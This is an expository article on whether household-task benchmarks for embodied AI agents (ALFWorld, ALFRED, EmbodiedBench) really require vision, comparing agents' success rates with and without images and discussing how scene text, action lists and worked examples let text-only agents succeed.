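# Text-only shortcuts in household-task benchmarks for embodied AI

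## Household benchmarks and what an agent in them is told

Household-task benchmarks are sets of simulated chores, such as heating a potato or putting a book on a desk, that measure how well an AI agent acts in a home. The agent is *embodied*, meaning that it acts step by step in a physical or simulated environment, where its earlier steps affect its later ones. When an attempt ends, a program checks the simulated room against the task's goal conditions. The main metric is the success rate, which is the share of tasks whose goal conditions are all met.

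An agent in a household-task benchmark gets a good deal of text along with its images, or in place of them. On several of these benchmarks, a text-only agent (one that receives no images) does about as well as a multimodal agent (one that receives images as well as text). Whether a high success rate is evidence that an agent can see therefore depends on what the text contains.

### The washed apple

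*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) opens with a request nearly the same as "put a washed apple in the fridge", and its account of cleaning tasks gives the steps. The agent finds an apple, picks it up, goes to a sink, turns on the faucet to wash it, goes to the fridge and puts the apple inside. If the fridge is closed, the agent has to open it first.

Most of this is the same in any kitchen, but a few facts depend on the particular one: which counter or table the apple is on, whether it is behind a cabinet door, whether the fridge is open and, after each action, whether the action worked. The agent has to find out these facts, guess them, or manage without them.

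The number of decisions a task takes depends on the size of the actions. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a low-level action as a command that a robot can execute directly, such as a short step forward or a change in the position of its gripper, and a high-level action as a sequence of these. In ALFWorld's text game, "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1" is a single high-level action. EB-ALFRED, one of the four environments in EmbodiedBench, uses smaller high-level actions, so the agent has to put the apple down in the sink, turn on the faucet, turn it off, and pick the apple up again. An agent restricted to low-level actions would have to steer every movement in between.

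A high-level action can also include visually searching for an object. Yang and colleagues give the example of "find a HandTowel", which might involve turning, scanning for the towel and moving towards it. If the simulator does all of this on command, the agent doesn't have to do it itself.

### Seven kinds of input

An agent at work on the apple task may receive any of the following:

- the instruction, which states the goal and sometimes adds directions for reaching it;
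- an image, usually the view from the agent's own position;
- a text description of the scene, for instance a sentence listing an apple and two mugs on the countertop;
- an action list, which sets out the permitted actions and is either fixed for the scene or updated at every step;
- worked examples, which are solved tasks placed in the prompt for the model to imitate;
- the history of the agent's earlier actions and of what followed them;
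- feedback on the last action, which may be a bare success/failure signal or a detailed failure message that also gives the reason, for example that the agent's hand is already full.

Only one of the seven is an image. Researchers usually supply the others as text, and several can contain the same fact. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of the software built around embodied agents, the agent receives a first-person image and a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. If the apple is on that list, the agent can learn that it is there without interpreting the image.

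### The task in symbols

Yang and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of acting when part of the situation is hidden. In the apple task its parts are these:

- The state sₜ is everything true of the kitchen at step t: where each object is, whether the apple is clean, whether the fridge is open. The agent never receives the state itself.
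- The action aₜ comes from a set of permitted actions, and turns the state into the next one, sₜ₊₁.
- The observation oₜ is what the agent receives at step t, which usually covers only the part of the room in front of it.
- The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing. It assigns a probability to each action, given the instruction and everything observed and done so far.
- The success condition is a test of the final state.

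*RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) expresses the success condition as a set of checks r₁, …, rₖ, each of which returns 1 or 0 for the final state. The agent succeeds if they all return 1. For the apple, the checks would be that some apple is clean, that some apple is in the fridge, and that a single apple is both. The checks do not depend on how the agent found the apple.

In Yang and colleagues' formula, the observation is only an image, so the agent has to look at it. Their actual prompt for EB-ALFRED also contains the action list, worked examples, the action history and feedback, which the agent can use as well. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, define the input in a way that is closer to what a model receives. At step t it is xₜ = (g, hₜ, oₜ, Mₜ), where g is the task, hₜ is a window of past observations and actions, oₜ is the current observation,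 and Mₜ is the list of currently permitted actions. They point out that the agent receives the state twice, since the observation describes it and the list shows what it allows. However, their agents work in a text game, so oₜ is text.

To cover both cases, split the observation into two parts, oₜ = (vₜ, wₜ). Here vₜ is the image and wₜ is all the text that arrives at step t, including any scene description, action list and feedback. Write g for the instruction and e for the worked examples. A multimodal agent then follows a policy of the form

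π(aₜ | g, e, a₁…aₜ₋₁, w₁…wₜ, v₁…vₜ)

and a text-only agent follows one with the images struck out:

π(aₜ | g, e, a₁…aₜ₋₁, w₁…wₜ).

A benchmark has a text-only shortcut if a policy that receives only text can succeed on a large share of its tasks, even though the benchmark is supposed to measure *visual grounding*, the ability to choose actions according to what the images show.

The definition covers only the tasks and the text that comes with them. A benchmark can therefore have a shortcut that a given multimodal agent doesn't take, because the agent may examine every image even when it doesn't need to.

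The text only has to help an agent choose good enough actions, even if it doesn't reveal the whole state. For example, if an apple could be in any of five places and the step limit allows the agent to try all five, the agent can succeed without knowing in advance where the apple is, as long as it gets a signal when it reaches the right place.

In principle, the performance gap between the best possible policy with images and the best possible policy without them measures how much a set of tasks requires vision. The policy with images can never do worse, because it could ignore them. Nobody can compute either optimum for a realistic benchmark, so researchers use an image ablation, in which they run the same agent on the same tasks with the images removed. This is an imperfect substitute because a real model can do worse with images than without them.

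### How the benchmarks were built

Much of this work uses one simulator. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes its 120 near-photorealistic kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, which 3D artists designed by hand from reference photos. Objects in these rooms can change state, as when a microwave opens, a loaf is sliced or a faucet is turned on. Some objects, such as fridges, sinks and tabletops, are *receptacles*, meaning they can hold other objects. An action fails if its preconditions are not met, so an agent cannot open a microwave from across the room.

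After every action, AI2-THOR returns a screenshot and a record of the current state of every object an agent can interact with. The facts about an object, such as an apple, are therefore always available in written form. The benchmark's designers decide how much of that record to pass on to the agent.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent only a first-person image and a written description of a household task, consisting of a goal and step-by-step directions. To interact with an object, the agent must mark the object's pixels in the image rather than just name it. A planning program with full access to the simulator generated 8,055 demonstrations across seven task types, averaging 50 steps each. Crowdworkers then watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote 25,743 descriptions. The best baseline model finished under 5% of tasks, against 91% for people, and a version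 without images finished almost none.

The ALFWorld paper calls ALFRED's actions low-level, while Yang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks classifies ALFRED as high-level. Both labels are understandable, because agents move through the room in single steps and turns, but a single "pickup" command covers a whole grasp.

ALFWorld followed a year later, from a team with the same lead author. It offers the same tasks in two versions, the rendered AI2-THOR world and a text game. The team made the text game by translating each ALFRED scene into a formal description and feeding that to TextWorld, an engine for text-based games. An episode of the text game opens with a line such as "You are in the middle of a room", followed by a list of the furniture, as shown in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026). The game lists what is on the countertop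 when the agent goes there, and what is in the fridge when the agent opens it.

Shridhar and colleagues paired the text game with the rendered world so that an agent could learn the abstract routine efficiently in text and then carry it out in the rendered world. Their agent, BUTLER, used an object detector to turn each image into a sentence like those the text game produces. They wrote that agents in the rendered world "must operate purely from visual input".

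ALFWorld keeps six of ALFRED's seven task types. The agent places an object, places two of the same kind, examines an object under a lamp, or cleans, heats or cools an object and then places it. There are 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" games take place in rooms from the training set, with the objects rearranged, and the 134 "unseen" games take place in new rooms. The washed apple would be a Clean & Place task, as are 27 of the seen games and 31 of the unseen ones.

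The unseen set has only 134 games, so each is worth about three quarters of a percentage point, and a lead of two or three points amounts to three or four games. Xu and colleagues note that the test tasks derive from ALFRED's validation data, which has only four unseen rooms, so the 134 games must share at most four rooms.

EmbodiedBench is the newest of the three, and its authors designed it for multimodal models from the start. It has 1,128 test tasks in four environments:

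- EB-ALFRED (300 tasks, high-level actions) adapts ALFRED. The agent picks from a list of 171 to 298 actions such as "find an Apple" or "open the Fridge", the exact number depending on the scene.
- EB-Habitat (300 tasks, high-level actions) runs on a different simulator, Habitat 2.0, with a fixed list of 70 actions. The agent can navigate only to receptacles and may have to visit several before it comes across the object it needs.
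- EB-Navigation (300 tasks, low-level actions) asks the agent to get as close as possible to a named object, using eight small movements, rotations and camera tilts.
- EB-Manipulation (228 tasks, low-level actions) puts the agent in control of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that set the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it is open.

An attempt ends after 30 steps in the high-level environments, 20 in EB-Navigation and 15 in EB-Manipulation. Yang and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the ability each is meant to test. In one group, for instance, objects are identified only by color or shape.

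The EB-Manipulation prompt gives the coordinates of every visible object, but under labels such as "object 1". An agent told to pick up the star therefore still needs the image to work out which object is the star.

The following table compares what an agent receives in ALFRED as its first baseline used it, in ALFWorld's text game, and in EB-ALFRED.

| Input | ALFRED (2019 baseline) | ALFWorld text game | EB-ALFRED |
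|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Goal and step-by-step directions | Goal only | Goal only |
| Image | Current first-person view | None | Current first-person view |
| Text description of the scene | None | Furniture at the start, then the objects at each place | None |
| Action list | 13 action types, without object names | Optional, updated at every step | 171 to 298 actions that name objects |
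| Worked examples | None in the input; the model trains on demonstrations | The experimenter's choice | 10, or 7 for long tasks |
| History | Last action and a running memory | The experimenter's choice | Earlier actions and their feedback |
| Feedback | None in text | Confirmation, or a stock line if nothing changed | Valid or invalid, possibly with a reason |

### Most ALFWorld agents never had images

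ALFWorld has a rendered half, but papers that report an ALFWorld score usually mean the text game. Chen and Chen call the benchmark a set of "embodied text games" and the default testbed for agents that alternate between reasoning and acting. Yang and colleagues mark it as not multimodal in their comparison. *Multi²* (2026) introduces it as a text-only benchmark, *HeMeR* (2026) uses it as a text-only setting, and *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) counts it among three text-based benchmarks, with the usual 140 and 134 test episodes. *State2State* (2026) trains and tests its agents in the text environment.

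Even within the text game, agents do not always receive the same input. The game can list the commands that are currently valid, and experimenters decide whether to show the agent that list. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) runs ALFWorld with and without the list in the prompt. Two papers can therefore report success on the same 134 games for agents that received quite different information.

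Some groups do use the rendered version. Xu and colleagues test their agent on both the text and rendered versions and rightly report the results in separate tables, since the two are different tests with the same name. The scores they collect for OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training are more than fifty points higher in the text game than with images. Most of the agents in the text table never received images.

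*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) names ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench as benchmarks on which text-only agents compete with multimodal ones or even beat them. In ALFWorld's text game, a written description replaces the image, and it never omits or misidentifies an object. A high score there may show that an agent can plan and search, but it cannot show that the agent can see. This is a fault only if someone treats the score as evidence of visual ability. EmbodiedBench supplies images, and its prompts for the household tasks don't describe the scene. If an agent still succeeds there without the images, the other text it receives must help it more than it seems to.

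Chen and Chen observe that a high success rate alone does not show whether an agent uses the state of the room beyond what a fixed routine needs, or which of its inputs it gets that state from. A multimodal agent that puts the washed apple in the fridge may have seen the apple, the sink and the fridge door, read about them, or followed a routine that works in most kitchens.

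## Scores with and without images

Researchers can test whether an agent needs its images by removing them or by replacing them with a written description of the same scene. These two experiments test different things, although people cite results from both as evidence that text-only agents perform about as well as multimodal ones. Removing the images takes away any fact that only they contained, whereas a written description keeps those facts and means the agent no longer has to work them out from a picture.

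An image ablation removes the image vₜ and leaves only the text wₜ. A replacement also removes vₜ but adds a description dₜ of the scene. If an agent does equally well with wₜ alone, the images were adding little for that agent on those tasks. If it does better with dₜ than with vₜ, it gets more from the description than from the image, perhaps because it processes text better than images, but it may still need the information about the scene.

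Tupini and colleagues note that text-only agents match or beat multimodal ones on ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench. The EmbodiedBench scores come from removing the images, and the ALFWorld scores come from replacing them with text.

### EmbodiedBench without its images

Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in all four EmbodiedBench environments, with and without images. Both models date from the summer of 2024. For the final version of their paper, in 2025, they tested 24 models with images but still tested only these two without them.

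They list success rates without margins of error. The margins in the table below are 95% margins for the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, calculated from the number of tasks n:

margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED, p₁ is 0.563, p₂ is 0.580 and n is 300, which gives 7.9 percentage points.

| Environment | Model | With images | Without images | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
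|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.0% | +1.7 | ±7.9 |
| EB-ALFRED | GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 31.3% | +7.3 | ±7.1 |
| EB-Habitat | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% | −3.0 | ±7.9 |
| EB-Habitat | GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 36.7% | +4.0 | ±7.6 |
| EB-Navigation | GPT-4o | 57.7% | 17.4% | −40.3 | ±7.0 |
| EB-Navigation | GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 8.3% | −24.5 | ±6.2 |
| EB-Manipulation | GPT-4o | 28.9% | 16.2% | −12.7 | ±7.6 |
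| EB-Manipulation | GPT-4o-mini | 4.8% | 6.6% | +1.8 | ±4.3 |

The formula treats the two runs as independent, although both used the same tasks. If an agent tends to succeed and fail at the same tasks with and without images, the true margin is smaller. For example, if GPT-4o's two runs on EB-ALFRED disagreed on only 60 of the 300 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points, which is still larger than the 1.7-point difference.

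GPT-4o's overall score on the household tasks hardly changed without images. It completed 169 EB-ALFRED tasks with images and 174 without, and 177 EB-Habitat tasks with images and 168 without. Over all 600 tasks, it completed 346 with images and 342 without. The images may still have helped, since the margins of error allow for a benefit of about 6 percentage points on EB-ALFRED and 11 on EB-Habitat. But those margins rule out a loss close to the one on EB-Navigation.

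GPT-4o-mini did better without images in both household environments. The gain on EB-ALFRED barely exceeds its margin of error, and with eight comparisons in the table, one such result could easily be due to chance. Across the 600 tasks in both environments, the model succeeded on 170 with images and 204 without, a difference of 5.7 points with a margin of error of 5.2. This is modest evidence that images hurt the smaller model's performance.

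Without images, GPT-4o's successes in EB-Navigation fell from 173 to 52. Its score on the long tasks, where the target starts out of view, fell from 55% to zero. In the other task groups, it still reached the target about a fifth of the time. The agent is prompted to move mainly forward and sideways, so even without images it presumably sometimes gets close enough to a target that happens to be in front of it.

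The loss in EB-Manipulation is smaller, perhaps because the prompt gives coordinates without object names, so a text-only agent can reach for an object without knowing which one it is. On the 36 tasks that describe objects by their appearance, GPT-4o succeeded 7 times with images and 7 times without. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11 of the 228 manipulation tasks with images, so removing them could not lower its score much. Yang and colleagues report that removing vision reduces performance on low-level tasks by 40% to 70%, which fits GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini on manipulation.

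EmbodiedBench concludes that benchmark designers should pay more attention to low-level tasks. But comparing EB-ALFRED with EB-Navigation doesn't isolate the size of the actions, because the text differs as well. EB-Navigation's text has neither the list of objects nor the reasons for failure that an agent can get in EB-ALFRED. The images could be necessary in EB-Navigation because the actions are small or because the text is uninformative.

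### Tasks that describe objects by their appearance

An average can hide a group of tasks that does need images. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat each have six groups of 50 tasks. Yang and colleagues built one group around color and shape, with instructions such as "Put a knife in a blue container onto the black table in the corner". In other groups, the instructions refer to objects through common knowledge (a fridge becomes a receptacle that keeps food fresh), add extra context to the request, identify objects by their position relative to other things, or require long sequences of actions. The table gives success rates in percent, first with images and then without.

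| Group | EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o | EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o-mini | EB-Habitat, GPT-4o | EB-Habitat, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64 → 62 | 34 → 42 | 86 → 82 | 74 → 82 |
| Common sense | 54 → 64 | 28 → 36 | 44 → 52 | 22 → 30 |
| Complex instruction | 68 → 70 | 36 → 46 | 56 → 58 | 32 → 34 |
| Visual appearance | 46 → 52 | 24 → 30 | 68 → 74 | 22 → 30 |
| Spatial awareness | 52 → 46 | 22 → 20 | 36 → 34 | 32 → 30 |
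| Long horizon | 54 → 54 | 0 → 14 | 64 → 36 | 14 → 14 |

Each group has 50 tasks, so each task counts for 2 percentage points. When success rates are near one half, the margin of error on a difference is close to 20 points. Most of the differences in the table are therefore compatible with no effect.

On the appearance tasks, both models did better without images in both environments. In total, they succeeded 80 times out of 200 with images and 93 times out of 200 without. That difference of 6.5 points is within the margin of error of nearly 10 points, so it doesn't show that images hurt performance. But images should help most on these tasks, and there is no sign that they did. Without images, a language model can still guess that "round red fruit", a phrase from another of the benchmark's examples, means an apple, and then look for an apple in the action list.

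The spatial tasks are the only group in which both models' scores fell in both environments, by a total of six tasks out of 200.

Two of the 24 differences exceed their margins, both on long tasks. Without images, GPT-4o-mini rose from no successes to seven on EB-ALFRED, while GPT-4o fell from 32 to 18 on EB-Habitat. Chance alone should push about one of 24 comparisons past a 95% margin, so neither result is secure. A drop as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance in roughly one in 200 comparisons, or in about one in nine sets of 24 comparisons. GPT-4o's 64% with images was also the highest score of all 24 models on those tasks, so it may have been partly luck.

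There are still reasons to take the drop seriously. Yang and colleagues also measured the share of individual goal conditions that an agent met, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. On the long EB-Habitat tasks, GPT-4o's share fell from 72.2% to 47.7% without images. In a typical long task, the agent must move a Rubik's cube, a wrench and a bowl to different places, and it may have to search for each object separately. An agent with images can see what is on a counter, but one without them may have to try picking the object up, and an attempt ends after more than ten invalid actions. Nobody has shown that this caused the drop, but one would expect blind guessing to exceed that limit in a long search.

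GPT-4o's overall score on EB-Habitat drops slightly without images, but only because of the long tasks. On the other 250 tasks, it succeeded 145 times with images and 150 times without.

### What went wrong when GPT-4o failed

Another way to look for the role of sight is to examine failures. Yang and colleagues took ten failed GPT-4o attempts from each group of tasks in EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, 110 in all, and sorted the errors by the stage where they arose. The agent first describes the image in words, then reflects and reasons, and then writes a plan. A perception error is a mistake in the description, such as naming the wrong object or describing one that isn't there.

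In EB-ALFRED, 55% of the errors were planning errors, 41% were reasoning errors, and only 4% were perception errors. In EB-Manipulation, 33% were perception errors, mostly because the model misidentified objects or their attributes, even though detection boxes marked the objects in the image.

The 4% is a small number of cases from 60 failed attempts. Some attempts must have contributed more than one error, because one subcategory accounts for 1% of the errors, and a single error out of 60 would be 1.7%.

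The error analysis fits the image ablation, since better perception would apparently have rescued few of these attempts. But it doesn't establish that GPT-4o used the images well. The largest subcategories in EB-ALFRED were missing steps (23%) and invalid actions, which are physically impossible interactions (22%). If an agent tries to open a fridge that is visibly open already, the mistake can count as a planning error, even though interpreting the image correctly would have prevented it. The sample also contains no successful attempts, so it can't show how often success depended on an accurate description of the image.

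Yang and colleagues also varied the quality of the images. Higher camera resolution improved EB-ALFRED scores by 2 to 4 points. On the base tasks in EB-Manipulation, removing the detection boxes lowered GPT-4o's score from 39.6% to 27.1% and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.5% to 29.2%. There are only 48 base tasks, so GPT-4o completed six fewer and Claude four fewer. The pattern agrees with the main result, but the samples are too small to make it strong evidence.

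### Newer models

The two models in the ablation are more than two years old, and newer agents have done much better on the appearance tasks. RoboAgent, which Xu and colleagues built from a model with only three billion parameters, scores 78% on EB-ALFRED's appearance tasks with images, while GPT-4o scores 52% without them. Text-only GPT-4o clearly left room for improvement, but comparing two different agents can't show how much of the gain came from using images. Xu and colleagues trained their model on 6,374 ALFRED tasks, so some of the gain may have come from better planning. Only running RoboAgent without images would separate the two effects.

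*SCOPER* (2026), a different benchmark that evaluates the planning models inside embodied agents, includes both of the experiments described above, with models from 2026. In one, black images replaced the real ones. In the other, the models received captions that GPT-6 Astra had written for each frame without knowing the task.

With black images, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept only 15% of the success rate they had with real images. Two mid-sized open models kept about 34%. The weakest models kept 46% to 64%, but their success rates with real images were below 9%. GPT-4o's score without images was 103% of its score with them on EB-ALFRED, 95% on EB-Habitat, 56% on EB-Manipulation and 30% on EB-Navigation.

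On *SCOPER*, the strongest models lost the largest share of their scores without images, even though strong models are good at guessing what a household task involves. The models could still produce some of the required actions, because the instruction implies many of them, but to finish a task they had to identify the right object, its state and whether their last action had worked. These results show that the EmbodiedBench finding doesn't always hold for capable models doing high-level planning. They don't establish that EB-ALFRED would now give a different result, because *SCOPER*'s tasks are designed to depend on observation.

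Every model tested succeeded more often with captions in place of the images than with black images. This is consistent with scores falling because the models lacked information about the scene, which the captions partly restored.

### Descriptions in place of images in ALFWorld

ALFWorld (2020) also allowed images to be replaced with text, because it has both a text game and a rendered version. Shridhar and colleagues trained the agent BUTLER in the text game and tested it in both versions without further training. In the rendered version, BUTLER relied on an object detector for descriptions and a controller to carry out its commands. They also tested it with perfect detection and control, with the simulator supplying the true list of visible objects and moving the agent straight to its destination.

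| BUTLER's input and control | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Images, with the object detector and ordinary controller | 19% | 10% |
| Rendered world, with perfect detection and control | 37% | 26% |

The text agent was the same throughout, so the fall from 40% to 19% doesn't mean it got worse at planning chores. With perfect detection and control, it recovered 18 of the 21 lost points in familiar rooms and 16 of the 25 in new ones. The remaining gaps of 3 and 9 points are within the sampling error for 140 and 134 tasks.

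The perfect version repairs movement as well as detection, and the experiment doesn't separate them, so the recovered points don't measure the effect of poor vision alone. The scores for single task types also show that the text and rendered worlds differ in ways other than detection and movement. When Shridhar and colleagues trained agents on one type at a time, the agent for cooling tasks succeeded in 91% of text games in new rooms, 19% from images, and only 27% with perfect detection and control. Most of its failures in the rendered world therefore had causes other than poor object recognition. For heating tasks the figures were 83%, 16% and 60%.

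Two details of the method affect the size of the gap in opposite directions. The team picked the best of eight training runs by its score in the text game, which favors the text scores. But the agent in the rendered world started with a list of the furniture and a ready-made map of where each piece stood, so it didn't depend on images for everything. The team calls the map a strong assumption.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a much stronger agent, RoboAgent. It completed 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks from images. In the text game, it completed 92.1% in familiar rooms and 94.0% in new ones, without extra training for text. The team changed only the parts of the agent that processed images, so that they processed text descriptions instead.

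In the text game, the text that replaces the images lists the visible objects and also gives the outcome of RoboAgent's last action. With images, RoboAgent has to judge the outcome for itself, for example whether it is now holding the apple.

Xu and colleagues collected scores from other papers for GPT-4o without special training. It scored 24.0% from images, and from text it scored 78.6% in familiar rooms and 83.6% in new ones. These scores come from different set-ups, so the exact gap means little, but it is far larger than RoboAgent's. RoboAgent's training included finding objects in images and describing their state, with the simulator's records as the correct answers. It scores more than fifty points above GPT-4o from images, but only 10 to 14 points above from text. The lead of text over images depends heavily on how well the agent interprets images.

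*EMAC+* (2025) also compares visual and text agents on ALFWorld. Its visual agent, which learns with the help of a language model, performs much like text agents that receive precise descriptions. When the researchers replaced random pieces of the visual agent's images and words in the text agents' descriptions, the visual agent was more robust. The advantage of text in ALFWorld thus depends partly on how accurate the game's descriptions are.

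Removing GPT-4o's images on EB-ALFRED made almost no difference to its score, while replacing them with text descriptions on ALFWorld raised its score by more than fifty points, although both benchmarks derive from ALFRED. The size of the ALFWorld gain strongly suggests that information about the scene is useful for such tasks. One difference is that EB-ALFRED's "find" command takes the agent to the object, while an ALFWorld agent has to go from one receptacle to the next until it finds the object. ALFWorld's descriptions help the agent locate objects, which EB-ALFRED's agent rarely has to do itself.

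A text agent's lead on ALFWorld is therefore no evidence that agents can succeed without scene information. The text equivalent of an image ablation would be to remove the descriptions as well, which Chen and Chen did in 2026 with six open models. With every observation emptied, the strongest model still solved 75% of the games in new rooms (about 100 of 134), although it did receive the list of permitted actions at each step.

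## Household routines the model already knows

Much of a household task is the same in every home, so an agent can choose many of its actions before it learns anything about the room. It may have learned the usual steps from general text, training on the benchmark, or worked examples in its prompt. It then needs information about the scene only where the room differs from the usual pattern.

### The steps of a heating task

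*LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as planners on ALFRED tasks. One worked example in its prompt lists 15 commands for the request "Place a microwaved potato in the sink". The table shows what in the scene could change each command, provided the earlier ones worked.

| Step | Command | What in the scene could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Find the potato, pick it up | If it is inside a closed cabinet or fridge, the agent has to open that first |
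| 3 | Find the microwave | Nothing |
| 4 | Open the microwave | The door may already be open |
| 5 | Put down the potato | There may be no room inside |
| 6–12 | Close the microwave, turn it on, turn it off, open it, find the potato, pick it up, close the microwave | Nothing |
| 13–14 | Find the sink, put down the potato | The sink may be full; a destination with a door may need opening |
| 15 | Done | Nothing |

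Nine of the 15 commands do not depend on the kitchen. The other six have obvious defaults, which are that the potato is out in the open, the microwave is closed and empty, and the sink has room. A planner that always assumes these defaults succeeds in every kitchen where they hold. To heat a plate and put it on a table, it only has to change two nouns in the commands.

Another example in the same prompt shows a kitchen where the defaults fail. The agent has to heat a cup that is inside a cabinet, so it needs three more commands to find, open and close the cabinet. Nothing in the instruction reveals this. (The instruction, "Moving a bowl to the shelf", doesn't mention heating either, which no image could have made up for.)

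The sequence is less predictable in ALFWorld, which has no such "find" command, so step 1 can turn into many steps that depend on the room.

In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, Jansen (2020) measured how much of such a plan a model can write from the instruction alone. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on pairs of ALFRED instructions and correct plans, then gave it new instructions without any information about the room. Each step of a plan consisted of a command, such as "put" or "heat", and up to two arguments, such as "spoon" and "mug". The model got 91% of the commands right, but only 74% of the first arguments and 65% of the second.

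GPT-2 produced a fully correct plan for 26% of the instructions. Most plans begin by sending the agent to the first object's location, which the instruction often leaves out. When GPT-2 was given that location, 58% of its plans were correct, so the location was the only missing fact for nearly a third of the tasks. Even then, 45% of the faulty plans that Jansen examined had wrong locations and only 4% had wrong objects, so GPT-2 had learned what to do and mostly lacked the locations.

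These figures come from comparing plans with reference plans, without running them. They could understate success in a simulator, because a plan counted as wrong if it performed two independent steps in a different order from the reference.

### A planner without images or feedback

Choi and colleagues did run their plans in a simulator. Their baseline planner chooses each command s from a set S by the rule

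sₜ = argmax p(s | i, s₁…sₜ₋₁), over all s in S,

where i is the instruction and s₁…sₜ₋₁ are the commands it has already chosen. The language model supplies the probability p, and its prompt also contains worked examples. In the notation used earlier for text-only agents, this is the policy π(aₜ | g, e, a₁…aₜ₋₁). It has lost the images v₁…vₜ and also the text w₁…wₜ that normally arrives during the task.

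The planner thus gets no description of the scene and isn't told whether its last command worked, so it could write its entire plan before entering the house. (A separate experiment tested a variant that received failure messages.) The available commands don't reveal anything about the room either, because every task uses the same 214 commands, taken from ALFRED's training demonstrations.

The simulator supplies some of the information the planner lacks. It stores the location of every object and carries out "find" on request, choosing the nearest object if there are several of the same kind. Choi and colleagues also left out the tasks that involve two objects of the same kind, because the planner could not tell them apart.

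GPT-3 completed 21.36% of a sample of about 200 tasks (44 successes and 162 failures), and GPT-4 completed 40.38% (84 of 208). The two scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through a chat interface, so the team had to change the procedure. GPT-4 received the list of commands in its prompt and wrote the whole plan in one go. But the new procedure was not easier in itself, since GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 10.58% with it.

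Both scores are far above that of ALFRED's original baseline, which had images and scored under 5%. But the difference is mainly because "find" and "pick up" handle much of the work that the baseline had to do itself.

Longer routines were not much harder for GPT-3. It succeeded on 20% to 30% of tasks of nearly every type, including heating and cooling, and did worse only when it had to stack objects. This makes sense if the extra steps in a heating task are always the same. Shridhar and colleagues had made a similar observation in the ALFRED paper about their trained model, which was relatively good at operating microwaves because the procedure hardly varies between tasks.

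Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 51 (31.5%) | Taking a pan when the task needs a pot |
| Wrong action | 46 (28.4%) | Picking up a tomato that should be sliced |
| Missing visual grounding | 21 (13.0%) | Reaching for an object inside a closed drawer |
| Ambiguous or incorrect instruction | 19 (11.7%) | The instruction says "glass" for a cup |
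| Lack of physical understanding | 15 (9.3%) | Putting an object on a table that is already full |
| Misunderstood instruction | 10 (6.2%) | Choosing the wrong kind of lamp |

If images had prevented only the 21 visual grounding failures, GPT-3's success rate would have risen from 21% to 32%. But sight could probably have prevented more than 13% of the failures. A planner that can see a pot on the stove and no pan anywhere is less likely to ask for a pan, and it could also see when a table is full. If images had also prevented all the wrong-object failures, the success rate would have been 56%. The true benefit of sight presumably lies between these two estimates, because some of the wrong choices came from misreading the request.

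EB-ALFRED's simulator is a corrected and extended version of LoTa-Bench's. This helps to explain why GPT-4o could complete 58% of the EB-ALFRED tasks without images. A planner with even less information had already completed 40% of a similar set of tasks, and GPT-4o received feedback and a list of actions fitted to the scene.

### Worked examples as a source of routines

Worked examples can teach a model new routines. They also show how a chore must be done in a particular simulator. In ALFRED, for instance, the agent heats a potato by turning the microwave on and immediately off again, which isn't how cookbooks describe heating food.

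Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples in the EB-ALFRED prompt on the 50 base tasks, the simplest group. With the usual ten examples, GPT-4o completed 64% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72%. With no examples, success fell to around 40%. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by about 24 points, with a margin of error of 19. Removing the images lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks.

Routines may not account for all 24 points. Examples also show the model how to format its answers, and an agent that misuses a command may fail even if it knows the routine. The agents without examples still had images, so their 40% doesn't measure what a text-only agent could do with household knowledge alone.

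The choice of examples also matters. When Choi and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA 2 13B different random sets of 12 examples, its success rate on ALFRED varied from 9.6% to 17.8%. On their other set of household tasks, WAH-NL, models did best with examples whose instructions resembled the current task's instruction.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this dependence in ALFWorld's text game. ReAct is a prompting method in which the model writes down its reasoning between actions. Its standard ALFWorld prompt contains two solved tasks of the same type as the current one, so an agent that has to clean something sees two examples of cleaning before it starts. The agents received the game's descriptions of the scene but no images.

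The team changed the examples but kept the tasks the same. The table shows success rates in percent, measured on 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the other models.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
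| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | Prompt too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Two of the same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |

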